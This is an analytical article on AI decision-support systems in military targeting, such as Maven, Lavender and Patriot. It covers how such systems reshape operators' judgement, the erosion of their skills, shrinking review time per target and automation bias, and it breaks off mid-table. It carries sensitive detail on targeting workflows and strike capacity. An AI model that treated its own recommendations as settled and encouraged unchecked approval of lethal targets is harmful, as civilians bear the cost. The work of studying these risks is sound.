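# Human and AI teams in military operations: how acting on AI advice changes operators' roles and responsibilities

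## What does it mean to augment an operator's judgement?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search sensor data for objects, combine reports from many sources, rank possible targets and draft plans of attack. When a person keeps the authority to decide, the software is a decision support system, which supplies information, rankings or recommendations that the person may follow or reject. Operators are the people who act on the system's output or pass it on to someone who does. They include intelligence analysts, targeteers (specialists who build the case for striking a particular object or person), battle managers who assign aircraft and guns, and the commanders who approve a strike.

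An operator's judgement is augmented when the operator forms it partly from AI output. It is still a human judgement, and the operator may have good reasons for it and will probably have to answer for it. But it is based partly on information from software whose workings the operator did not see. How much of it is based on that information depends on which stage of the process uses the software.

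### From objective to strike

NATO's joint targeting doctrine defines a target as any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability. The United States has entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower. Forces choose and strike targets through a targeting cycle, which varies between countries' doctrines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published versions into four phases. First, commanders set the goals. Staff then identify and list targets and work out the best means of attacking each one. During mission execution, forces find the person or object and attack. Finally, analysts assess whether the attack worked.

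Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy from moving supplies across a river. Analysts search imagery and intercepted communications for bridges, depots and convoys. Targeteers record what each candidate target is, what the enemy uses it for and what stands next to it. Planners propose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, a legal adviser reviews the file, and the commander or a delegate approves it. A crew then confirms that the target is at the location given in the file, and fires.

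American doctrine divides this work more finely. An older edition from the Department of Defense listed six phases, from "end state and commander's objectives" to "assessment", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) assigns roles to a targeting coordination board, a joint fires element and a targeting working group. The older edition also distinguishes planned targets from unscheduled targets of opportunity. Staff may have to do all this work in minutes for a target of opportunity.

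So the final approval follows many other decisions, most of them made by people who never fire a weapon. Blanchard and Bruun add that the phases overlap and loop back, and that a decision to use force can originate in any of the first three phases. Ekelhof (2018) argued in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that anyone who wants to understand human control over weapons should start with how militaries actually do targeting.

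### Where the software comes in

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented example of decision support in this process. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Engineers trained computer-vision models, which label objects in images, to do the first pass through the footage. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said of the human analysts of that period, "They get lazy, they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things" (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

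Maven's basic task is still to find objects. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the models search live drone and satellite feeds and mark each potential target with a yellow box on the operator's screen. People remain responsible for validating the labels. The system builds on detection with data fusion, which merges many feeds into one picture. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts now see on a single map material they used to collect from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts.

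The next step is to match weapons to targets. The operator selects a detection and moves it into a workflow, where an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. Public demonstrations show this ranking of strike assets more clearly than any ranking of targets. Blanchard and Bruun note that systems elsewhere reportedly nominate and prioritise targets, for instance by flagging a person whose daily movements correlate with those of people already under suspicion.

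The newest layer is large language models, which work with text and can answer questions in ordinary language. A former technology chief for Maven, whom CSIS cites, said that these models help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, find patterns across thousands of detections and develop candidate plans, known as courses of action. This seems to be a big step, because an analyst can check the label "truck" against the picture of the truck but has no similar way to check a statement about what an enemy commander intends.

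The people using the AI have also changed. Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the programme, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that its founding chief wanted to bypass the intelligence branch and give AI directly to the people who run operations. Operations staff are the main users of the Smart System. Doubting sources is part of an intelligence analyst's job, but people on an operations floor may not all have that skill.

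The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves, in October. Much of the new use is unrelated to strikes. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists logistics, readiness and budgeting. *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA) describes a tool inside Maven that reads diplomatic cables and summarises those likely to affect the movement of troops and cargo.

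Most public information about Maven comes from officials who champion it and from Palantir, the company that develops it. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that Stanley's public demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" and left out much of what the platform does. CSIS, which relies in part on unpublished Palantir documents, states that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of analytical rigour, but it gives figures only for the speed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the AI reduced harm.

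### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The same former official complained that people who watched the demonstration concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East. "It isn't," the official said. These viewers confused decision support with an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Sari (2026) finds that most definitions centre on this capacity, and that armed forces have so far used such weapons mostly against targets such as incoming missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians.

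Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with decision support systems phase by phase. Autonomous weapons operate only in mission execution, while decision support can be used almost anywhere in the cycle. Blanchard and Bruun judge that its use in setting a campaign's overall goals is still more aspiration than fact, though wargaming software may influence those goals indirectly. In target identification, decision support nominates and prioritises targets, and at least one company has advertised a chatbot that helps to choose a munition. In mission execution, it tracks people and objects or suggests an available weapon. In assessment, it helps to estimate the damage.

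Autonomous weapons and decision support systems also differ in what people decide. With an autonomous weapon, someone approves a general description of a target in advance, such as a type of radar signal, and the weapon applies it to whatever its sensors detect. Such a weapon need not contain any AI, and some writers include landmines. With decision support, the operator decides about a particular building or vehicle. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it.

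The whole safety case for decision support depends on that last step, so its quality matters. Public debate tends to describe it in terms of a loop. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) gives the usual definitions. A person *in* the loop must authorise the release of force, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. A person *on* the loop supervises a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may have only a short time to veto. When people are *out of* the loop (Bode writes "off"), the system identifies, tracks and attacks with no human involvement or oversight.

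These labels indicate little more than where in the process a human gives permission. Two operators can both be in the loop and still make decisions that are hardly comparable. One may have the full video, half an hour, a colleague who knows the district and a commander who accepts a refusal, while the other has a still image, a set of coordinates and forty more cases waiting. Bode objects that a person at the tail end of an algorithmic process can be "ornamental rather than meaningful", and that talk of the loop draws attention away from earlier work such as preparing data. The demand for meaningful human control, which is control that is substantive and not merely formal, arose partly in response to this worry.

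### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

A more useful description comes from research on cockpits and control rooms. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), proposed that designers stop asking how automated a system is as a whole. They divided the work into four stages that roughly follow how a person handles information:

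- **Information acquisition:** sensing, and bringing data to the operator's attention.
- **Information analysis:** combining the data and inferring something from them, such as what an object is or where it will go next.
- **Decision selection:** choosing among possible actions.
- **Action implementation:** carrying out the choice.

A designer can choose how far to automate each stage independently of the others. For decision selection, the three researchers used a ten-step scale. At the bottom, the computer offers no help. Higher up, it lists the options, then narrows them to a few, then suggests one. Around the middle, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, or unless a person vetoes it in time. At the top, it decides and acts without regard to the person. The loop labels cover only the decision and action stages.

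Information acquisition also has degrees, and the difference between highlighting and filtering matters a great deal for targeting. Software that highlights an item leaves the rest of the raw picture visible, as Maven does when it draws a yellow box on a live video feed. Software that filters removes what it does not select, so an operator who works from a list of detections without the video cannot notice what is missing.

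The military tools Maven, "Where's Daddy?" and Patriot combine the stages in different ways. "Where's Daddy?" is an Israeli system that, according to press reports cited by Blanchard and Bruun, uses mobile-phone location data to alert operators when a person already marked as a target is at a given place. Patriot is an American air-defence missile system with a manual mode, in which the operator fires, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires. The grades below are rough because public descriptions of all three are incomplete.

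| Stage | Maven Smart System | "Where's Daddy?" | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | High: models mark objects in many live feeds | High: phone-location data | High: radar picks up aircraft and missiles |
| Information analysis | High: fusion on one map, patterns across detections | Narrow: infers that a chosen person is at a given place | High: sorts threats from other traffic |
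| Decision selection | Middle: ranks strike options, and the operator picks | None in form: the target is already on a list, though the alert prompts the timing | High: selects the target |
| Action implementation | Low: the operator orders the strike | None: people carry out any attack | Manual mode: the operator fires. Auto-fire mode: the system fires |

Patriot is hard to classify as either decision support or an autonomous weapon. Blanchard and Bruun use it to argue that the classification can depend on configuration and rules of engagement as much as on the machine. Patriot detects and selects targets the same way in manual and auto-fire modes. If it misclassifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, it launches in auto-fire mode, while in manual mode it presents the aircraft to the operator as a target ready to engage.

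"Where's Daddy?" is close to the opposite case, with a small inference and no automated action. Yet it infers a person's location from their phone, which someone else may be carrying. The phone's location also doesn't show who else is in the building. People make every later choice, but they base it on an alert that leaves out who has the phone and who else is there.

An invented example shows how far acquisition and analysis can shape a decision that a human still makes. An area contains 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them military. A detector marks 80 of the military vehicles and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 civilian ones. The operator now has 125 marked vehicles to judge, more than a third of them civilian. Suppose the operator rejects all 45 errors, so that every strike that follows is a correct human decision. The detector has still excluded 875 vehicles before any person looked at them, including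 20 military vehicles that the commander would have wanted to know about. If the marked vehicles are also ranked and the operator has time to review only the top 25, the ranking determines which 100 nobody will examine.

Real operators are not perfect, and the numbers also exclude anything the detector was not built to find. A model trained to detect missile launchers would not mark a family living next to one. Blanchard and Bruun say that wrong information about the presence of civilians can lead an operator to misjudge the risk of an attack. They argue that the safeguard depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output, but operators have no output to challenge for the 875 unmarked vehicles.

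Bode cites the 2000 paper in connection with a tradition of dividing labour between people and machines according to what each does better, and repeats an old objection to that tradition, that handing a task to a machine changes the rest of the human's work and creates weaknesses nobody planned for. This is a fair objection to treating the four stages as independent, and the vehicle example shows a change in one stage altering the work in another. The four-stage model is still much better than the loop for locating where a system affects a judgement.

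### Teammate or tool?

Military documents often call the operator and the software a human-machine team. The term can mean only that people and AI systems pursue one goal through tasks that depend on one another, but some writers mean much more by it.

In *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Peter Layton argues that human-machine teams involve "shared cognition". He sees the team's agency as the sum of human and artificial intelligence, and the team as a new kind of actor in war. He concludes that designers can and should choose how much weight to give the human and the machine. He also argues that human-machine teams will drift towards wars of attrition, because machines give more weight to what can be counted. His examples are Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines battlefield information, and Lavender,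 an Israeli system that identified suspected members of Hamas. He writes that operators often approved Lavender's recommendations after 20 seconds. Layton calls the link between Delta and Ukraine's static front "conceivable, but unprovable", and an army short of men and shells has other reasons to dig in, but his claim about design does not depend on that link.

Others insist on the word "tool". Palantir's UK chief, Louis Mosley, calls Maven "a support tool" and says that the military is accountable for its use in combat, according to TechBriefly (2026). This position is convenient for a supplier, but there is a serious argument for it, which concerns duties. Unlike software, a human colleague who recommends a strike has duties. The commander can ask him why, send him back to look again, and discipline him if he was careless. An operator who treats a ranking as a colleague's considered opinion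 may assume that somebody has already checked it, when that was the operator's job. The operator can end up as what Blanchard and Bruun call "a passive approver of system recommendations".

The armed forces that talk most about teaming still tend to treat AI as a tool. Bode finds that American and British documents describe a hierarchy in which humans are in charge and draw on the machine's strengths. She thinks this is too simple. In her account, agency, the capacity to make choices and act, arises from the interaction between people and machines, and the balance can lie nearer to one or the other depending on the practice. The system is not quite an ordinary tool for an operator who could never have searched the data without it and who sees only what it presents.

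Distinguishing the two claims resolves much of the disagreement. Layton and Bode describe how a judgement is formed, and the vehicle example suggests that they are right about the software's share in it. The argument from duties concerns who must answer for the judgement, and nothing in Layton and Bode's description implies that a ranking algorithm can answer for anything. Inferring either claim from the other can obscure who is responsible. Saying "the team decided" can hide the person who approved the strike, and saying "it is only a tool" can hide the people who shaped the choice long before the operator saw it, including those who labelled the training images and decided what the detector would look for.

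## How does the operator's job change?

An imagery analyst used to spend most of a shift searching images for things. With software such as Maven, the analyst spends more of the shift checking whether the software has found the right things. The analyst then makes each decision with different knowledge of the place on the screen, even if the job title and the screen stay the same.

### From searching to judging

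Most accounts of the old job come from people who wanted to replace it, but they agree on the outline. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, describe five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Analysts reviewed perhaps 4% of the footage American drones recorded, according to GZERO World's *AI Goes to War* (2026). Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven in its early years, said people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS quotes this figure, which is surely an impression rather than a measurement.

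*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. Together with the CSIS explainer, it gives a fair picture of how the operator's job changes.

| Step | Before | With Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Analysts watch video and scan images for anything of interest | Models mark objects, and analysts look at the marks |
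| Gather other evidence | Analysts consult separate systems and carry results between them | One map brings the sources together |
| Identify | Analysts work out what an object is | Analysts confirm or reject a proposed label |
| Pass the case on | Staff match a weapon and seek permission by hand | Software ranks the available weapons and carries the request up the chain of command |

Suppose an analyst spends a morning searching video of a town for a fuel depot. By the time she finds a likely yard, she has also noticed that farmers' lorries use the same road and that children cut behind the yard on their way to school. Nobody asked her to look for this, but it will make her hesitate before judging a lorry at the gate. An analyst who receives the yard from an AI system as a marked box in a single image has to think of looking for those facts and then find them.

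This loss is easy to exaggerate. If Cukor is even roughly right, analysts used to spend much of their time fetching data, which taught them nothing about the town. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, counted eight or nine systems that people moved detections between by hand. Analysts who watched 4% of the footage had context for only a few places.

Analysts also miss whatever the software doesn't mark. The newsletter item *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* reports tests in which Maven identified about 60% of objects and human analysts identified 84%. Those figures are old and the models have changed since, but GZERO World's interview with Manson reports that computer vision still regularly does worse than people.

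Suppose 1,000 military vehicles are spread evenly through a body of footage. Analysts who watch 4% of it and recognise 84% of the vehicles they see will find about 34. Software that scans all of it and recognises 60% will find 600. But in the 4% that analysts used to watch, the software will find only 24, compared with the analysts' 34. Commanders presumably had analysts watch the places that mattered most, so the software may do worse than people there.

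The gain in coverage is still real. Manson told Hendrix that in an early trial in Somalia, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. The gain in speed also looks large. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs part of Maven, said one targeting cell had cut its timeline from hours to minutes during an exercise.

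People now also decide at fewer points. Staff at the 18th Airborne Corps told Manson that a person used to act at six points in their decision cycle. With Maven, software took over three of those points and a person only supervised at a fourth, which left two, including the commander's final decision to strike. Manson reported this in 2023 and 2024, so the current number may be lower.

In principle, this should free analysts to spend longer on difficult cases, but that depends on what commanders do with the time saved. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped to use the system to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting targets both chosen and dismissed. For a cell of 20 people, that comes to 72 seconds of one person's time per decision.

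### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before anyone applied it to targeting. Her paper dealt mainly with industrial plants, where computers were taking over the job of controlling continuous processes. Designers automated the tasks they knew how to specify and left the rest to people. They also expected people to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

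Operators need more skill to take over from a failing system than to run it routinely, but they acquire and keep that skill through routine operation. Bainbridge pointed out that people build knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and can retrieve it quickly only if they use it often. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned running it by hand, but their successors never had that practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

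Maven failed in this way in 2022, when American forces used it in support of Ukraine. Its algorithms had been trained on desert scenes and could not recognise tanks in snow. Manson told GZERO World that their success rate was about 30% until engineers gathered new images and retrained them. The analysts at the time had presumably learned to search imagery without much help, but an analyst who joins in 2026 may never have done so.

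Targeting only partly resembles the plants Bainbridge described. Her operator could sit for hours with nothing to do, while an analyst with a long queue of objects marked by a model gets constant practice at judging them. The part of analysis most at risk is therefore the ability to search a scene without prompts and notice something that no model has marked.

Some of the best recent evidence on whether using AI erodes operators' skills comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using software that marks suspected growths on live video of the bowel. They compared examinations performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth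 that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, and their visual search was much like an imagery analyst's. But the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

People who learn a task with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers worked with a software library new to them. On a test afterwards, those who'd had an AI assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the rest. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying if the operator's future job is to check a machine's work. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who simply had it write the code.

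An older simulator study suggests that pilots who rely on automation lose thinking skills sooner than hand-flying skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots and found their hand-flying rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

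None of these studies involved targeting analysts, and the effect could be much larger or smaller for them. A force could measure it directly by having its analysts search a sample of footage without the marks every few months.

### Twenty people and 5,000 targets

How much judgement an analyst can exercise also depends on the time available. Officials, journalists and contractors repeat two claims relevant to this, that with Maven 20 people now do the work of 2,000 and that the United States can hit 5,000 targets a day, but the evidence for both is thin.

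The staffing claim seems to go back to Probasco's August 2024 brief. She wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors without attributing quotations to them, and watched one exercise. She doesn't say whether "performance" meant the number of targets, the time per target or something else, and she gives no error rate for either cell.

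Later claims are stronger. By May 2025, Whitworth said the 20 people could "match and even exceed" the old cell. Chad Wahlquist, an architect at Palantir, said he had seen "stats" showing a reduction from 2,000 intelligence officers to 20, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. But Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the system's development at the corps, has claimed a smaller saving. He said a tenth of the usual staff could plan a campaign as large as the one in Iraq, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which draws on The Economist.

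O'Callaghan may have meant a whole planning staff rather than a targeting cell, which would explain some of the large gap between one-tenth and one-hundredth. Either way, any improvement since 2003 is not due to AI alone, because satellites, networks and data storage also got better. The 20 people also depend on many others outside the room. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies that helped build the system.

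The figure of 5,000 comes from a single unnamed NGA official, whom Manson cites in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an extract from her book. The official told her that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that large language models had raised it to 5,000. These figures describe capacity. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives the same numbers for targets that the system could "process", while CSIS calls the fivefold rise an increase in "targeting speed". Hitting targets, processing them and working faster are different things, since a force could process 5,000 candidates in a day and strike 50.

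The strike rate recorded in the Iran war was lower. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 6,000 in the first ten days, according to Bateman and Manson. That averages about 600 a day, or roughly 550 after the first day. Manson cautioned that the first-day total may not be due to AI, and forces usually begin a campaign with a list of targets prepared beforehand.

At such rates, 20 reviewers working eight hours each would have 576 seconds per target if there were 1,000 targets, and about 115 seconds if there were 5,000. The table also includes the average rate in Iran and the case in which two people check every target separately.

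| Targets a day | One review per target | Two reviews per target |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 16 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 9 minutes 36 seconds | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 5,000 | 1 minute 55 seconds | 58 seconds |

This illustration doesn't describe any real headquarters. It combines a staffing figure from one army corps with a capacity figure for the whole United States, and US Central Command has far more than 20 people. It assumes that every target in the middle column gets exactly one review, that reviewers do nothing else for eight hours, and that candidates arrive evenly. It also ignores rejected candidates. If reviewers reject half of what they see, they must look at 10,000 candidates to approve 5,000, and the time for each falls to 58 seconds.

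Some targets may not get even one review. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order, and that they have less and less time to do so. Manson argues that the military should disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to check each target. Public information is scarce even about the worst cases. By mid-July, the Pentagon had issued no official statement on the February strike on a school in Minab, which killed at least 157 people according to Woodcock and Dorsey's *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

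The best argument for augmentation is that most cases are easy, so reviewers can spend longer than the average on the hard ones. If 4,500 of the 5,000 targets are tanks in open country and take 30 seconds each, the other 500 could have almost 15 minutes each. This works if reviewers can tell the easy cases from the hard ones at a glance, but a civilian lorry that the software has labelled as a missile carrier with high confidence will look like an easy case.

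Nadibaidze argues in *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* that having a human present doesn't guarantee judgement, and that analysts and operators need time and space to deliberate. In two minutes, an operator can probably look at an image and read a summary, but would hardly have time to ask for a second image from another angle or phone someone who knows the town.

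Manson describes one army artillery targeteer who was sceptical of the system at first but later changed his mind. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as he reviewed potential targets, with little information about why the software had flagged them. This could be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's cue instead of seeking other evidence, or a sensible response to a system that had usually been right. The published summary doesn't include the number of targets that were sound or the time he spent on each.

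GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* describes operators in general as "increasingly clicking" accept, but it bases this on one man's experience, which doesn't establish a trend. Still, Bainbridge had given a reason to expect something similar. If a computer is given a job because it can weigh more information faster than a person can, the person can't check its decisions as they are made and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A targeteer whose screen merges so many data feeds is in much the same position.

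### Jobs around the system

Some of the judgement that analysts used to exercise now belongs to the people who choose, adjust and maintain the software. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, call those who work between developers and users "integrators". Integrators tell developers how people will use the system and tell users what it can't do. They help to choose and test the data, fit the output to existing procedures, train users to interpret it, and plan for when the system has to be switched off. Müller and colleagues say that integrators go unnoticed as long as they do their job well, so people are too quick to blame a design fault or user error when something goes wrong. Their article is about decisions to go to war, which they think involve more unknowns than the military's well-rehearsed decisions about how to use force, but the division of labour applies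 to both.

Maven needed an integrator almost at once. The first algorithms in Somalia assessed each frame of video separately, so the marks flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using the algorithms. Maven's managers then sent someone who understood the analysts' job to work with them. This person got the analysts to try again and helped settle design questions, such as whether the mark should be an outline or a solid blob. A blob might hide a weapon on someone's shoulder and so affect a decision to shoot.

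At the 18th Airborne Corps, a contractor called ECS Federal did part of this work on a larger scale, adding and dropping suppliers in response to soldiers' feedback. Operators also took on the new duty of reporting faults. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, they worked with its developers to improve it. Operators can only report such faults if they can still recognize the right answer, a skill that automation may weaken.

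Data stewards, who look after the records the software uses, have also become more important. In Maven's first years, its staff went from unit to unit asking for data and found cupboards of old footage they couldn't read. Data stewards have to make such material usable, label it accurately, keep it up to date and control who sees it. A targeteer who approves a strike in two minutes relies on their work, usually without knowing who did it.

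Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes calling people who work with autonomous or opaque AI systems "handlers" instead of "users", on the model of dog handlers. He argues that systems that adapt to their surroundings will always be somewhat unpredictable. A dog handler can't inspect the dog's reasoning either, but learns through long practice when to rely on the dog. The handler also remains responsible for what the dog does, and Wood thinks the comparison makes responsibility for AI systems easier to trace.

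The proposal has several strengths. It treats competence as something a person develops with a particular system and can't get from a list of dos and don'ts. It also encourages a more exact kind of trust. Wood points out that a system might find enemy vehicles reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby, so a good handler would know both how often the system is right and what it doesn't look for. The comparison also suits decision support. When a sniffer dog alerts at a suitcase, the handler opens the suitcase. Similarly, an analyst would be using a yellow box well by treating it as a reason to look further.

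Wood concedes that the comparison breaks down in many places, and he developed it for autonomous and opaque systems in general, not for targeting software in particular. Maven combines the work of more than 50 companies, and the corps developed it in 90-day cycles, so what an operator has learned about its behavior can go out of date without warning, while a dog remains the same animal from week to week. Maven also has so many users that few of them could work with it as closely as a handler works with a dog.

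Lack of feedback may be the biggest obstacle. A dog handler who opens an empty suitcase learns immediately that the dog was wrong. A targeteer may wait days for a damage assessment, and a picture of a collapsed building doesn't establish that it was a fuel depot. Without feedback, years of using a system could make an operator more confident in it but no better at catching its mistakes.

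## When do operators rely on AI too much or too little?

An operator relies on a decision support system when its output determines or changes the operator's decision. Reliance is observable behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure by asking people. An operator can rely on a system without trusting it. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that American officers can approve systems they don't trust. An officer might do this because the commander expects it, or because the queue is too long to clear without the system.

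Operators rely on a system appropriately when they follow it where it is right and override it where it is wrong. Sometimes this means not intervening at all. The US Navy, for example, tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*).

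### Errors in both directions

| What the software does | What the operator does | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a farmer's lorry as a missile launcher | Accepts the label | Commission |
| Fails to mark a real launcher | Doesn't look beyond the marks | Omission |
| Correctly labels a vehicle as an ambulance | Overrules the label and treats the vehicle as a military truck | Rejection of good advice |

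Automation bias usually takes two forms. Operators follow wrong advice from the system (an error of commission), or they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject good advice from software.

Rejecting good advice can kill civilians too. The American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

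A wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias. Suppose the software recommends a bad target, and an operator approves it after checking two other sources that both agree with the software. Experiments that measure only final decisions can't distinguish this operator from one who approved it without checking.

### Why good systems get less scrutiny

Checking AI advice takes effort, and people avoid effort where they can. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues link automation bias to this habit. They also describe "moral buffering", in which a person defers to a machine partly to feel less guilty if the decision turns out badly.

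In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. An analyst who is watching two video feeds and answering messages is therefore likely to check an AI's advice less well.

Operators may also defer to an AI system because it seems authoritative. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), points out that operators may feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles complex data, or fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves right. In the armed forces, rank could add to this pressure. Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) notes that people sometimes trust AI because they see others using it, and that military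 leaders set the norms their subordinates follow.

People also rely more on advice when a task is hard or rushed. In an experiment on identifying aircraft, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and sometimes allowed less time. The effect was similar when the advice came from a human analyst.

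In targeting, the most important cause of over-reliance may be experience with a system that is nearly always right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

As an AI system improves, skipping checks looks more sensible because operators spend more time checking for each mistake they find. A mistaken strike, however, does as much harm as before. Suppose a full check takes two minutes and the system is wrong once in 50 recommendations. An operator who checks everything spends 100 minutes for each mistake found. If engineers improve the system until it is wrong once in 500, that rises to 1,000 minutes, or almost 17 hours.

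If an AI system makes an average of one mistake in every 50 recommendations, and the mistakes are independent, an operator still has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing 50 correct recommendations in a row. But mistakes often cluster, as Maven's did in the snow in Ukraine, so a long run of good advice can end abruptly after the operator has stopped checking.

### Cockpits and mammograms

In the classic experiment on automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does automation bias decision-making?*) compared students who performed a simulated flight task with a computer aid to students who performed it without one. The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the sample was 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid.

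The students without the aid performed better. *Automation*, an abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, reports that both groups faced the same events, so the researchers could attribute the errors of omission to the aid and not to general carelessness. It also reports that the aided students did modestly better than the others when the aid worked properly. The aid helped a little most of the time and did harm when it failed, so its overall value depended on how often it failed and how much each failure mattered.

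Professional experience doesn't seem to remove the problem seen in students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline-style "glass cockpit" pilots, who fly with computer displays, in similar scenarios. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that had not been there. If an investigator asks an operator after a bad strike what other evidence supported the target, the operator could give an honest but false answer.

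The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, even though they read this kind of image every day.

### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn ran a far larger experiment in which 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer each. In most rounds, after the participant gave a first answer, a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst offered an identification, and the participant could then keep or change that answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested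 or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after AI advice depended on their "AI background", a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The table gives the predicted probability of switching at the lowest level of each measure, the peak of the curve and the highest level.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
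|---|---|---|---|
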